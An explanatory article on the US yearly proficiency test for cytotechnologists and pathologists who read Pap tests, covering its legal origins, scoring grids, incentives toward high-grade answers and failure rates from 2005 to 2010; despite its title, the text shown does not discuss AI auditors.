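# Testing the people who read Pap tests: the US proficiency test for cytotechnologists and pathologists, and what it implies for certifying AI alignment auditors

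## What is a Pap test, who reads it, and why does US law test the readers one by one?

The Pap test is a microscopic examination of cells from the cervix, the lower end of the uterus, to find cancer and the changes that precede it. George Papanicolaou first suggested it in 1928, and according to *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* it took almost 15 years to win general acceptance. Since 2005, everyone in the United States who screens or interprets Pap tests for patient care has had to pass a yearly proficiency test, in which an examiner scores their readings of ten glass slides against known reference answers. Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014), who work on the version run by the College of American Pathologists (CAP), call the requirement "unique in medicine". They write that no other federal rule obliges licensed physicians or certified technologists to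 pass an annual test before they may practise a skill they have already trained in. Roughly 10,000 to 12,900 people a year took the test in its first decade.

Nearly all cervical cancer begins with human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted infection that usually clears without treatment. If it persists, the cells of the cervix may change, at first mildly and then more seriously, and a small share of these changes become cancer. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Macios and Nowakowski, 2022) puts the time from infection to invasive cancer at 10 to 12 years or more in the great majority of cases, which gives screening time to find the changes early. The National Cancer Institute's *Cervical Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* attributes a fall of at least 80% in cases and deaths to regular Pap testing. The evidence is consistent but observational, because nobody has run a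 randomized trial of the Pap test. The same summary estimates 13,360 new invasive cases and 4,320 deaths in the United States in 2025. A molecular test for the virus detects more of the serious lesions than the Pap test does and is now used for part of the screening. Laboratories still read Pap slides alongside it, and also use them to decide which HPV-positive women need a closer examination.

### The slide and its two readers

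A clinician scrapes cells from the cervix with a brush or spatula and smears them on a glass slide of about 25 by 50 millimetres. In the newer liquid-based method, the cells go into a preserving fluid first, and the laboratory then lays them on the slide in a thin layer. In both methods, the laboratory stains the cells so that their structure shows under the microscope. The reader spends five to ten minutes scanning the slide at low magnification, through roughly a thousand fields of view, and switches to a higher power wherever something looks wrong. In 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* described the job as staring at hundreds of thousands of cells to find a handful that might indicate cancer. About 95% of patients' slides are normal, according to the Health Care Financing Administration's *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2000), a notice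 from the agency now called the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS).

A cytotechnologist, a laboratory specialist with typically about a year of dedicated training, screens the slide first and refers anything suspicious to a pathologist. The pathologist is a physician who makes the final interpretation and takes medical responsibility for it. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, cytotechnologists alone evaluate and report most negative Pap tests, and so most of the results that patients receive. Laboratories give some of these negative slides a second reading, either a 10% sample or those of high-risk patients.

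A pathologist reviews any cell the cytotechnologist flags and can overrule a false alarm, but if the cytotechnologist misses an abnormal cell and reports the slide as negative, usually no one else looks at it. Some pathologists work without a cytotechnologist and screen slides themselves. Crothers and colleagues counted about 300 of these primary-screening pathologists among each year's test takers.

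Reading a slide takes two skills. The reader has to locate the abnormal cells and then decide what they are. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), a proposal to reform the test, calls the first of these "locator skills", and its history of the test shows that a test can measure one skill without the other. In 1995 three institutions tried out prototypes of a computer-based test. CLIAC, the federal advisory committee on laboratory quality, judged the prototypes adequate for testing whether people could identify cells, but asked for another that would also test whether they could find them.

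Studies of missed lesions suggest that finding the abnormal cells is a large part of the difficulty. In one comparison that Macios and Nowakowski review, 34 of 43 slides wrongly reported as negative held fewer than 100 abnormal cells, against 5 of 45 slides correctly reported as abnormal. But a reader who finds only a few abnormal cells also has less to judge them by, so the comparison doesn't separate the difficulty of finding cells from that of interpreting them. Interpretation is also unreliable. On almost 5,000 slides from a trial of women with equivocal or low-grade results, agreement between readings had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

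A cytotechnologist needs both skills, but a pathologist who receives a slide with the suspicious areas already marked mostly needs the second. The federal regulations (eCFR) allow for this by letting a pathologist who routinely sees only slides that a cytotechnologist has already examined take the test on a set screened by a cytotechnologist in the same laboratory. A pathologist who does primary screening must take it on an unscreened set.

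No reader can catch a lesion if the brush never picked up the abnormal cells or if blood and inflammation hide them. Testing readers can only help with the other misses, where the cells were on the slide and the reader called it normal anyway. Studies in the same review estimate that these make up anywhere from 4.6% to 61% of the false negatives examined.

### Four answers, and what each means for the patient

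For each slide in the test, the reader chooses one of four response categories, and the regulation defines what belongs in each. The National Cancer Institute's *HPV and Pap Test Results* describes what a patient with the corresponding result can expect, though doctors now also consider her age and earlier results.

| Category | What is on the slide | What usually follows for the patient |
|---|---|---|
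| A: Unsatisfactory | Too few cells, air-dried cells, or cells hidden by blood, inflammation or lubricant | Another Pap test in 2 to 4 months |
| B: Negative or benign | Normal cells, or harmless changes from repair, inflammation, treatment or an infection other than HPV | Routine screening continues |
| C: Low-grade lesion | Cell changes from HPV, or mild precancerous change | Further testing to make sure nothing more serious is present |
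| D: High-grade lesion or cancer | Moderate or severe precancerous change, or cancer cells | Colposcopy (inspection of the cervix through a lighted magnifying instrument), usually with a biopsy; then treatment where the biopsy calls for it |

Category D ranges from moderate changes, which sometimes disappear on their own, to invasive cancer. In all these cases, the patient needs prompt follow-up. Everyday reports also use finer categories than the proficiency test's four. They include several "atypical" results, which the proficiency test doesn't offer, for cells that look abnormal but don't clearly fit one category. The most common abnormal finding, atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance, is one of these.

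The harm from missing a lesion depends on its grade. Most low-grade lesions matter little. According to a National Cancer Institute summary, about 70% of the mildest abnormalities regress within six years, and about 6% of mild lesions progress to a severe lesion or worse. For severe lesions, the summary gives the risk of progression to invasive cancer as 10% to 20% in one passage and as about 30% over many years without treatment in another. A woman whose high-grade lesion is reported as negative will probably not have another test for three years or more.

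Because lesions grow slowly, a later test can still catch one that an earlier test missed. A single Pap test detects between 55% and 80% of high-grade lesions, and the misses include errors in both sampling and reading. If each test detected 70% and the errors were independent, two tests in a row would miss only 9%. The errors are probably not independent, since a lesion high in the cervical canal is hard to sample every time, so two tests probably miss more than 9%, but still less than the 30% that one test misses.

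A false alarm causes a woman anxiety and leads to a colposcopy, perhaps a biopsy, and sometimes treatment. About half of the women who have regular Pap tests undergo additional diagnostic procedures, and about 5% receive treatment for low-grade lesions, which often regress without it. Misreading accounts for only some of this, since many of the lesions were real. Treatment usually means removing a cone of tissue from the cervix, which in rare cases weakens it and raises the risk of premature birth in a later pregnancy. A missed high-grade lesion is more serious because it can be fatal, and the proficiency test penalizes it more heavily than a false alarm.

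### A law about individuals

In late 1987, Walt Bogdanich wrote articles in *The Wall Street Journal* that blamed missed cervical cancers on overworked cytotechnologists, poor quality control and badly educated staff. His reports on faulty laboratory testing won a Pulitzer Prize the next year. Both houses of Congress held hearings in the spring of 1988, and the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) became law that year.

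CLIA covers every kind of medical laboratory, but it sets separate standards for examining cells. These include a limit on the number of slides one person may screen in 24 hours, rules for rescreening, and inspections by people able to judge the work. The standards, in the U.S. Code's *Certification of laboratories*, also require "periodic confirmation and evaluation of the proficiency of individuals" who screen or interpret slides. This includes "announced and unannounced on-site proficiency testing of such individuals", done "to the extent practicable, under normal working conditions".

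The word "periodic" in that sentence sets no interval, so the government chose to test yearly. "Screening or interpreting" covers both cytotechnologists and pathologists. Unannounced on-site testing has to take place at the readers' own workplaces, and doing that nationally requires a very large stock of slides. Two consumer organisations went to court over "normal working conditions", arguing that the test allowed readers far more time per slide than their daily work did. An appeals court held in 1996 that the words "to the extent practicable" meant the government did not have to reproduce the workplace exactly, though the court still wanted a better explanation of the time limit. Congress knew that it was ordering something that did not yet exist nationally. In its report, the House committee told the health department to develop a test for cytology slides or foster the development of one.

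The word with the largest effect is "individuals", because all other proficiency testing under CLIA tests the laboratory. A testing programme sends samples, the laboratory analyses them as it would a patient's, and the result counts as the laboratory's whichever employee did the work. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* describes the general test as a way to evaluate "a laboratory's performance", which includes its methods and equipment as well as its staff. Under the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, a laboratory needs a score of 80% in bacteriology, chemistry, haematology and most other fields, and it counts as unsuccessful only after failing two testing events in a row or two out of three. Only the Pap test has a rule that "each individual" must take the test and pass. The laboratory must still make sure that its readers are tested, and it faces sanctions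 if it does not.

US law tests Pap test readers individually at least as much because of the 1987 scandal, which concerned the people reading the slides, as because the test depends on a human eye. Dependence on a human eye cannot be the whole explanation, since identifying blood cells and parasites also takes a trained person at a microscope, and for that work the law requires a score only for the laboratory.

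Many in the profession wanted the ordinary arrangement, in which the requirement applies to the laboratory as a whole. In 1993 CLIAC recommended that the government seek a change in the statute to allow this. In a 2005 letter, 103 members of the House of Representatives suggested that CMS had invented individual testing in its regulations. CMS was right to disagree on that point. It wrote in its 2009 proposal that scoring laboratories instead would be "contrary to the plain language of the statute".

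It is harder to say whether Congress was right to require individual testing. One argument for scoring the whole laboratory is that patients receive the laboratory's report, which is often the work of two people, and one may catch the other's mistake. But a laboratory average can hide a weak reader. If nine readers scored 95% and the tenth scored 60%, the average would be 91.5%, well above the passing mark in most other specialties. Maryland, which tested individuals years before the rest of the country, found higher failure rates among certain people and groups, notably pathologists working without cytotechnologists. CMS thought laboratory scores would probably have hidden these differences. Individual testing also makes sense for negative slides, because a single cytotechnologist may read and report them. This argument is weaker for abnormal slides, which two people normally examine.

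The main dates are these:

- 1988: Congress passes CLIA, with the requirement to test individuals.
- 1992: The health department publishes the rules of the test, which still apply.
- 2005: Testing begins nationwide, after CMS approves the first programme able to offer it across the country.
- 2011: CMS (2011) withdraws the reform it had proposed in 2009, and the existing rules stay in force.

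## How does the test work, and what answers does its scoring reward?

Once a year the reader has two hours to examine ten glass slides under a microscope and assign each to one of the four response categories. The pass mark is 90 out of 100. These terms were still in the eCFR in August 2026.

Every box must hold at least one slide from each category, which leaves the testing programme free to choose the other six. The eCFR also requires the boxes to be comparable, so that the test is equally fair to everyone, but it sets no number of high-grade slides beyond the one. Candidates have two hours for ten slides, or twelve minutes a slide, a pace the government borrowed from Maryland's test. That is generous compared with a cytotechnologist's legal maximum of 100 slides a day, which the 2009 proposal from CMS puts at about 12.5 slides an hour, or just under five minutes each.

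CMS now lists two approved programmes, run by CAP and the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP). Readers normally take the test in their own laboratory, with at least 30 days' notice. According to CAP's *PAP PT Program General Information* (2025), the laboratory director picks at least two proctors, who must pass an exam on proctoring every year. Under the guidance in CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and CLIA Programs* (2006), readers sign a statement that they examined the slides independently and shared no results during or after the test. Under the same guidance, the slides are to be prepared in much the same way as the ones they read every day, so that someone who sees only liquid-based slides doesn't have to take the test on conventional smears.

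### Who has to take it

CAP Today's *Onboarding in gyn and nongyn cytopathology* explains that anyone who examines or interprets even one Pap test for clinical purposes during a calendar year must take the proficiency test. This includes temporary staff, and people who only check their colleagues' slides if the check could change a diagnosis. Researchers and instructors are exempt as long as their readings play no part in any patient's diagnosis.

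The manual for laboratory inspectors, which CMS revised in September 2025, exempts cytotechnologists and pathologists from the proficiency test in the calendar year they first pass their certification or board exam, because that exam has already shown an initial level of competence. Residents are also exempt because they work under constant supervision and aren't responsible for the final diagnosis. Fellows, who are physicians in further specialist training, must pass the test if they examine and interpret Pap slides. A reader who works at several laboratories names one of them and takes the test there. Anyone who misses the test without an accepted excuse scores zero.

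A pathologist who doesn't do primary screening can choose between a fresh box of slides and one in which a cytotechnologist has dotted the suspicious areas. The marked box comes with the cytotechnologist's answers. This follows the daily routine, but it also makes the pathologist's score depend partly on the cytotechnologist's work. If the cytotechnologist has overlooked a high-grade lesion, the pathologist receives a slide with no dots marking the lesion and the answer "negative", and will fail unless they disagree with that answer.

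Laboratories that share work can easily break the rules here. Crothers and colleagues warn that if the cytotechnologist marks the test slides at a laboratory with a different CLIA certificate from the pathologist's, regulators treat this as a forbidden referral of test samples. This applies even if the two laboratories divide up patients' slides in the same way, so one of the two people has to travel.

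### What happens after a failure

A reader who scores below 90 goes through a series of retests, and the consequences grow at each step.

| Attempt | Test | What follows a score below 90 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 slides, 2 hours | A retest within 45 days of the notice of failure |
| Second | 10 slides, 2 hours | Remedial training in the area of failure. A colleague re-examines every Pap slide that the reader evaluates after the notice, until the reader passes the next test |
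| Third | 20 slides, 4 hours | The reader stops examining Pap slides at once, and needs at least 35 hours of formal continuing education before trying again |
| Fourth and later | 20 slides, 4 hours | The same as after the third |

Under the rules, a reader who fails once can keep working without restriction and doesn't have to take any training before the second attempt. Crothers and colleagues, citing a 2011 conference of specialists, report that most laboratories provide no training at this stage. For most people, then, the second attempt is the same test with ten different slides, and passing it is no evidence that they have improved.

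After a second failure, the reader can keep working only if someone else checks every slide. CMS requires that person to be qualified and to have passed the test in the current year. This is a nuisance for a large laboratory, but a pathologist who works alone would presumably have to find a colleague elsewhere. Only a third failure stops a person from reading Pap slides, and they can return after completing the 35 hours of education and passing a test on another 20 slides. There is no limit on the number of attempts. A reader who hasn't passed by the end of the calendar year must pass that year's test before taking the new one.

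CMS penalizes the laboratory for failing to act, not for employing someone who failed the test. If a laboratory doesn't get its readers tested and retested, or skips the training or the re-examination of slides, CMS can limit its certificate to exclude Pap tests and suspend its Medicare and Medicaid payments for them. CMS's *Publication of Proposed Regulations for Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009), a memo to state inspectors, also mentions fines of up to $10,000. In the memo, CMS promised not to sanction a laboratory that enrolled everyone, tested them on time and followed the steps after each failure. CMS marked the memo as expired in December 2025, but the regulation behind it is unchanged on these points.

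### The two scoring grids

The points for each slide depend on the reference answer and the reader's response. A correct answer earns 10 points, so a perfect score is 100. The regulation has one scoring grid for pathologists and another for cytotechnologists.

Points for a pathologist, ten-slide test:

| Reference answer | Response A: unsatisfactory | Response B: negative | Response C: low-grade | Response D: high-grade |
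|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Unsatisfactory | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: Negative | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C: Low-grade | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| D: High-grade or cancer | 0 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

Points for a cytotechnologist, ten-slide test:

| Reference answer | Response A: unsatisfactory | Response B: negative | Response C: low-grade | Response D: high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Unsatisfactory | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
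| B: Negative | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C: Low-grade | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| D: High-grade or cancer | 0 | −5 | 10 | 10 |

The grids differ in six cells, where the cytotechnologist earns five points more than the pathologist. In all six, the reader calls a slide abnormal but is wrong about the grade or about whether there is an abnormality. Cytotechnologists earn more because a pathologist can still correct their mistakes, while CMS holds pathologists to a stricter standard because they are "ultimately responsible for all diagnoses made in the laboratory".

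Columns C and D of the scoring table are identical for a cytotechnologist, so the four categories on the answer sheet are scored as three: unsatisfactory, negative and abnormal. A cytotechnologist who can't tell a mild change from a cancer loses no points for it. The American Society for Cytotechnology therefore suggested merging the two categories, which would leave three choices that match the decisions cytotechnologists make at work.

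The only score below zero in either grid is the −5 for calling a high-grade slide negative. A reader who makes this mistake fails even with the other nine slides right, because the 90 points from those slides drop to 85, which is below the pass mark. The regulation has no separate rule for this automatic failure. The next table gives the scores for this and other mistakes when the reader gets every other slide right.

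| Mistakes | Pathologist | Cytotechnologist |
|---|---|---|
| One high-grade slide called negative | 85, fail | 85, fail |
| One high-grade slide called unsatisfactory | 90, pass | 90, pass |
| One low-grade slide called negative | 90, pass | 90, pass |
| One negative slide called high-grade | 90, pass | 95, pass |
| Two negative slides called high-grade | 80, fail | 90, pass |
| Three negative slides called high-grade | 70, fail | 85, fail |
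| Low and high grade confused twice | 90, pass | 100, pass |
| Low and high grade confused three times | 85, fail | 100, pass |

A reader can miss a low-grade lesion completely and still pass, which is defensible because most such lesions go away without treatment. A reader can also pass after calling a slide with cancer unsatisfactory. This is stranger, but the milder penalty makes some sense because an unsatisfactory result brings the patient back within months.

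The table also shows why a pathologist whose slides have been marked by a cytotechnologist can't just copy the cytotechnologist's answers. A cytotechnologist who calls two negative slides high-grade passes with 90, but a pathologist who gives all the same answers fails with 80. A cytotechnologist who calls three low-grade slides high-grade loses no points, while a pathologist who agrees loses 15.

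The 20-slide retest has its own grids, with 5 points for a correct answer and −10 for a high-grade slide called negative. Nineteen correct answers and one such miss make 95 − 10 = 85, so a single miss still means automatic failure. Other mistakes lose half as many points as on the shorter test, so the retest is no stricter about them in proportion to its length. A pathologist can call two negative slides high-grade and still pass, and a cytotechnologist can do so with four.

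### Why it pays to call a doubtful slide high-grade

Readers are often unsure, but the test lacks the "atypical" categories of everyday reports, so they have to commit to a definite answer. Suppose a reader believes a slide is high-grade with probability p and otherwise negative.

If a slide has probability p of being high-grade and is otherwise negative, a pathologist who calls it high-grade earns 10 points when that is correct and nothing when it is not, for an average of 10p. Calling it negative loses 5 points if the slide is high-grade and earns 10 if it is negative, for an average of 10(1 − p) − 5p = 10 − 15p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.40. Above that, calling the slide high-grade earns more points on average, even when p is below 0.50 and the slide is more likely to be negative.

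A cytotechnologist gets 5 points for a false alarm, so the high-grade answer earns an average of 10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 5p. The negative answer earns 10 − 15p, as before. The two are equal at p = 0.25. A cytotechnologist who thinks a slide is twice as likely to be negative as high-grade therefore still earns more points on average by calling it high-grade.

These thresholds correspond to a judgment about how bad each mistake is. Compared with the correct answer, missing a high-grade slide loses 15 points, while a false alarm loses a pathologist 10 points and a cytotechnologist 5. Under these grids, a miss is therefore one and a half times as bad as a pathologist's false alarm and three times as bad as a cytotechnologist's. On the 20-slide test, false alarms lose only half as many points, so the ratios double to three and six, and the thresholds fall to 0.25 and about 0.14.

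By themselves, these weights are not harsh. Most people would think a possibly fatal miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. But a score of 90 has the same effect as a score of 100, and a score of 85 means a retest, so sensible readers would try to maximise their chance of reaching 90 rather than their average score.

If the other nine answers are right, calling the tenth slide high-grade guarantees at least 90 points, whatever the slide is. A reader who calls it negative fails with probability p. Pathologists and cytotechnologists therefore have a better chance of passing if they answer "high-grade" whenever p is above zero, even if they are 99% sure that the slide is negative. Answering "low-grade" or "unsatisfactory" also keeps the total at 90 or above, so the reader can fail only by answering "negative".

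Of course, nobody knows during the test that the other nine answers are right. A pathologist who calls a negative slide high-grade uses up the whole margin of 10 points, and will fail if there is a mistake anywhere else. The best answer therefore depends on how confident the pathologist is about the other slides. Let a be the probability that the other nine are all correct, and b the probability that they contain mistakes costing 5 or 10 points, which would still leave room to pass. Assume also that doubts about one slide have no bearing on the others. Then:

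- The high-grade answer leads to a pass with probability p(a + b) + (1 − p)a.
- The negative answer leads to a pass with probability (1 − p)(a + b).

The high-grade answer is better when p is greater than b/(a + 2b). For a pathologist with an 80% chance (a) of having the other nine right and a 20% chance (b) of having lost 5 or 10 points on them, the threshold is about 0.17. It falls to zero as the pathologist becomes certain of the other nine, so the incentive to answer "high-grade" is strongest for pathologists who are sure of their other answers. If the pathologist has definitely lost 5 or 10 points already, the threshold is 0.50, and the more likely answer is the better one to give.

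It is also stronger for cytotechnologists. They lose only 5 points for a false alarm, so they can make one, lose another 5 points elsewhere, and still pass. The same formula applies if a is the probability that they lost no more than 5 points on the other nine slides, and b the probability that they lost exactly 10. If a is 95% and b is 5%, a cytotechnologist does better to call the slide high-grade whenever p is above about 0.05.

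Calling every slide high-grade is still risky, because a pathologist can pass with at most one false alarm and a cytotechnologist with at most two. In a box with five slides that are negative or unsatisfactory, a cytotechnologist who answered "high-grade" ten times would score 75. But the rules allow a box with one unsatisfactory slide, one negative slide and eight abnormal ones, and on that box the same cytotechnologist would score 90 and pass without examining any of the slides. A testing programme would have little reason to assemble such a box, but only its choice of slides, and not the scoring, prevents someone from passing this way.

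### Are these the right penalties?

Professional bodies objected to the grids soon after national testing began. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006) wrote for a consortium that included CAP and ASCP. They traced the grids to patient-management rules dating back to the late 1960s. Under those rules, a woman with a low-grade result often had another Pap test later, while one with a high-grade result went for colposcopy and a biopsy. A pathologist who confused the two grades sent the patient for the wrong follow-up, so losing half the points was reasonable.

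By 2006 the guidelines recommended colposcopy for both low-grade and high-grade results. A large trial had found that about a quarter of women with low-grade results had a high-grade lesion. The consortium therefore wanted pathologists to lose only a quarter of the points for confusing the two grades. This seems right, though the distinction still had some value. If a woman's colposcopy found nothing, she received closer attention if her Pap result had been high-grade.

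The consortium also wanted to replace the −5 for a missed high-grade slide with a zero, so a reader who missed one could still pass with 90. The thresholds for average points would rise to 0.50 for pathologists and 0.33 for cytotechnologists, so a pathologist would have no reason to favour either answer. Birdsong and colleagues saw "no justification" for penalising a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm. This is hard to reconcile with their proposal to give full marks for calling a negative slide unsatisfactory, on the ground that the patient suffers little more than the inconvenience of a repeat test. If harm to the patient decides the penalty, a missed cancer should lose more points than a false alarm.

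A better argument against the automatic failure is that it lets a single slide decide the result. CLIAC raised a further problem in 2006. If one miss is enough to fail a reader, the testing programmes may be reluctant to put more than one high-grade slide in a box. The test would then contain very few of the slides on which a mistake matters most. The committee gave no count of the slides in actual boxes, but programmes do have an incentive to limit high-grade slides, because each additional one gives every customer another chance to fail.

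CLIAC also objected to the partial credit for cytotechnologists' false alarms, which is based on the assumption that the pathologist will catch the mistake. If the pathologist agrees with it, the patient may undergo unnecessary procedures that, in the committee's view, can leave her infertile. CMS accepted both objections. The grids it proposed in 2009, and later withdrew, would have dropped the credit and ended the automatic failure for a single miss, partly to reduce what it called the "gaming aspects" of the test.

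The grids also affect how well a pass measures a reader's skill. Suppose two pathologists are equally good at telling cells apart. Both are correctly sure of nine slides and think there is a 5% chance that the tenth is high-grade. One calls it negative, the more likely answer, and will fail one time in twenty. The other calls it high-grade and is certain to pass. Their chances of passing differ only because one is more willing to raise a false alarm.

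## Who fails, on which errors, and how has that changed since 2005?

In 2005, the first year of national testing, 1,177 of the 12,831 people who took the test (9%) failed on their first attempt. The failure rate was 7% for cytotechnologists, 10% for pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist, and 33% for primary-screening pathologists (156 of 468). The overall rate fell to about 3% within three years and has stayed near that level.

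In Maryland's earlier tests, 38% of primary-screening pathologists failed in 1990 and 24% in 1995, while failure rates in the other two groups were 4% to 6%, according to CMS's *National Cytology Proficiency Testing Update* (2005).

### What became of the people who failed in 2005

*Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* gives the failures at each attempt in the table below, and the last column is calculated by subtraction. The bottom row includes a few temporary staff.

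| Reader | Failed first test | Failed second | Failed third | Failed fourth | Failed and never passed a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologist | 447 of 6,530 | 17 of 435 | 2 of 13 | none taken | 18 |
| Pathologist with a cytotechnologist | 570 of 5,812 | 45 of 556 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 29 |
| Primary-screening pathologist | 156 of 468 | 45 of 132 | 3 of 16 | 1 of 1 | 56 |
| All | 1,177 of 12,831 | 110 of 1,128 | 8 of 60 | 1 of 4 | 104 |

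Of the 1,177 people who failed, 1,018 passed on the second attempt and 55 on a later one. One person failed a fourth test, and the other 103 dropped out, nearly all after their first or second failure. The counts don't show why, but according to CLIAC's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee Summary Report* (2006), Thomas Bonfiglio, medical director of ASCP's testing programme, told a meeting in June 2006 that few people truly fail and that more stop reading Pap tests after failing the first set. Primary-screening pathologists were less than 4% of those tested but more than half of the 104 who never passed.

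Failing the first test was a poor predictor of failing the second. Cytotechnologists who had failed the first test passed the second 96% of the time, compared with a first-test pass rate of 93% for all cytotechnologists. The corresponding rates were 92% and 90% for pathologists with a cytotechnologist, and 66% and 67% for primary-screening pathologists. Some of the weakest readers may not have taken the second test. Counting every absentee as a failure lowers the second-test pass rates to 94% for cytotechnologists and 90% for pathologists with a cytotechnologist, which are still no lower than those groups' first-test rates. The rate for primary-screening pathologists falls to 56%.

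Results were similar in the next two years. In *Final 2006 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*, 95% of readers passed the first test and 94% of those who retook it passed the second. In *Final 2007 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* (2008), both rates were 96%. People who had just failed probably prepared harder for the retest, though they didn't have to.

The number of people who failed and never passed a retest fell from 104 in 2005 to 76 in 2006 and 27 in 2007. Repeated failure is now very rare. In CAP's programme, six physicians and no cytotechnologists failed two or three retests between 2006 and 2013, according to Crothers, Blond and Chmara.

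### Missed lesions and false alarms

In 2005 the Midwest Institute for Medical Education, whose programme ASCP later took over, tested about 96% of US Pap test readers. Wiseman analysed the results for CMS in *National Cytology Proficiency Testing Update* (2006). Her test counts appear to include retests.

| Reader | Slides put in the right category | Tests failed | Automatic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
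| Cytotechnologist | 57,617 of 62,781 (92%) | 438 of 6,596 (7%) | 244 (3.7% of tests) |
| Pathologist with a cytotechnologist | 54,677 of 58,072 (94%) | 606 of 6,187 (10%) | 168 (2.7% of tests) |
| Primary-screening pathologist | 5,569 of 6,224 (89%) | 200 of 604 (33%) | 71 (11.8% of tests) |

Pathologists who worked with a cytotechnologist put more slides in the right category than cytotechnologists did, but they failed more often, probably because their scoring grid was stricter. Birdsong and colleagues concluded that the grids also seemed to cause the difference in pass rates between the professions at an earlier workshop.

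The difference between the two scoring grids explains less about why primary-screening pathologists failed. Both grids give the same penalty for missing a high-grade slide, and these pathologists failed because of that error three times as often as cytotechnologists.

*Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (Ducatman, Bentz and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 37,029 first tests from the first four years of CAP's programme, which began in 2006. Cytotechnologists failed 3.4% of the time (614 of 18,264), and about three-quarters of those failures were automatic. Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist failed 4.2% of the time (728 of 17,346), and primary-screening pathologists failed 13.7% of the time (194 of 1,419). False alarms caused most failures in both groups of pathologists, 56% in the first and 64% in the second.

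Ducatman and colleagues attribute the failures of primary-screening pathologists to false alarms, and found that more of this group would have passed on the cytotechnologists' grid. But 70 of the group's 194 failures had other causes. Those 70 are 4.9% of the tests the group took, which is higher than the cytotechnologists' failure rate from all causes. Primary-screening pathologists therefore fail more often than the other test-takers even without counting false alarms.

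Lack of practice may be one reason. A CLIAC member said in 2006 that many of these pathologists might screen slides only rarely, some just one day a year. They also take the test without a cytotechnologist's marks and answers, so comparing them with pathologists who have that help is partly comparing one reader with two.

### Do readers change their answers because of the scoring?

The scoring gives readers a reason to call a doubtful slide high-grade, and there is some evidence that they do. Jonathan Hughes and colleagues compared results on the same slides in CAP's educational programme, where mistakes carry no penalty, and in the 2006 test. According to the summary in *Analysis of appealed cases in PT* (Lane, 2009), readers taking the test were more likely to call negative slides abnormal and less likely to call abnormal slides negative. This suggests that they had become more cautious.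 CAP had picked these slides because readers did well on them, so slightly worse results the next time would not be surprising, but that would not explain why readers did better on the abnormal slides.

Moriarty and colleagues (2009) studied automatic failures in 2006 and 2007 and found that readers called about 1% of high-grade slides negative. Based on results from the 2004 educational programme, they had expected 1.2% for conventional slides and 2.2% for liquid-based ones. They thought the rate was lower because readers chose "high-grade" whenever they hesitated between that and "negative". Other possible reasons they gave included CAP's removal of poorly performing slides in 2007 and the loss of people who had failed in 2006.

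A larger study, *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* (Crothers, Booth and colleagues, 2014), found a weaker effect. It used 420,079 responses to measure how often readers called a negative slide high-grade. The rate was 1.0% in the educational programme from 2000 to 2005 and 0.9% under testing from 2006 to 2011. Among pathologists it fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, although the researchers had expected it to rise. They suggest that pathologists were accepting the cytotechnologists' answers.

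The mix of slides also changed, which helped keep the overall rate steady. Ordinary negative slides, with no specific infection or repair, fell from half of the negative responses before testing to 38% afterwards. Slides with a yeast infection, which readers seldom mistake for a high-grade lesion, rose from 15% to 31%. On ordinary negative slides, the rate of these false alarms rose from 1.0% to 1.4%. Defensive reading therefore seems to have a real but small effect, adding about four false alarms per 1,000 readings of ordinary negative slides.

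### Appeals

Someone who fails CAP's test can contest a slide. Three pathologists then read it without knowing the reference answer or the test-taker's answer. CAP grants the appeal unless all three give the reference answer and find the slide technically sound.

In 2006, 589 people failed CAP's test, and 155 of them appealed, contesting 86 slides. CAP granted 45 appeals, involving 21 slides, and 43 of these people then passed. Most appeals came from readers who had called a high-grade slide negative. Crothers, Moriarty and colleagues (2009) report in *Appeals in Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing* that 42% of the people who contested a high-grade slide won their appeals, compared with 8% of those who contested a negative slide.

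So at least 7% of the failures depended on a slide that failed expert review. The true share may be higher, because three-quarters of those who failed did not appeal. Field validation, in which CAP first tries a slide on many ordinary readers, had not prevented this. On each contested slide, more than 90% of those readers had given the reference answer. The three referees never unanimously agreed with the person appealing, which suggests that the slides were ambiguous rather than simply mislabelled.

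### The results from 2005 to 2025

The next table shows how many of the people who took the first test each year failed it. The counts for 2005 to 2020 come from CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results*, and those for 2021 to 2023 come from a later edition. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*, which has only rounded pass rates for 2024.

| Year | All readers | Cytotechnologists | Pathologists with a cytotechnologist | Primary-screening pathologists |
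|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,177 of 12,831 (9.2%) | 447 of 6,530 (6.8%) | 570 of 5,812 (9.8%) | 156 of 468 (33.3%) |
| 2006 | 678 of 12,572 (5.4%) | 290 of 6,375 (4.5%) | 310 of 5,747 (5.4%) | 78 of 450 (17.3%) |
| 2007 | 453 of 12,460 (3.6%) | 203 of 6,260 (3.2%) | 200 of 5,766 (3.5%) | 50 of 434 (11.5%) |
| 2008 | 380 of 12,368 (3.1%) | 168 of 6,184 (2.7%) | 165 of 5,742 (2.9%) | 47 of 442 (10.6%) |
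| 2009 | 357 of 12,346 (2.9%) | 153 of 6,064 (2.5%) | 152 of 5,861 (2.6%) | 52 of 421 (12.4%) |
| 2010 | 377 of 12,070 (3.1%) | 191 of 5,898 (3.2%) | 153 of 5,782 (2.6%) | 33 of 390 (8.5%) |
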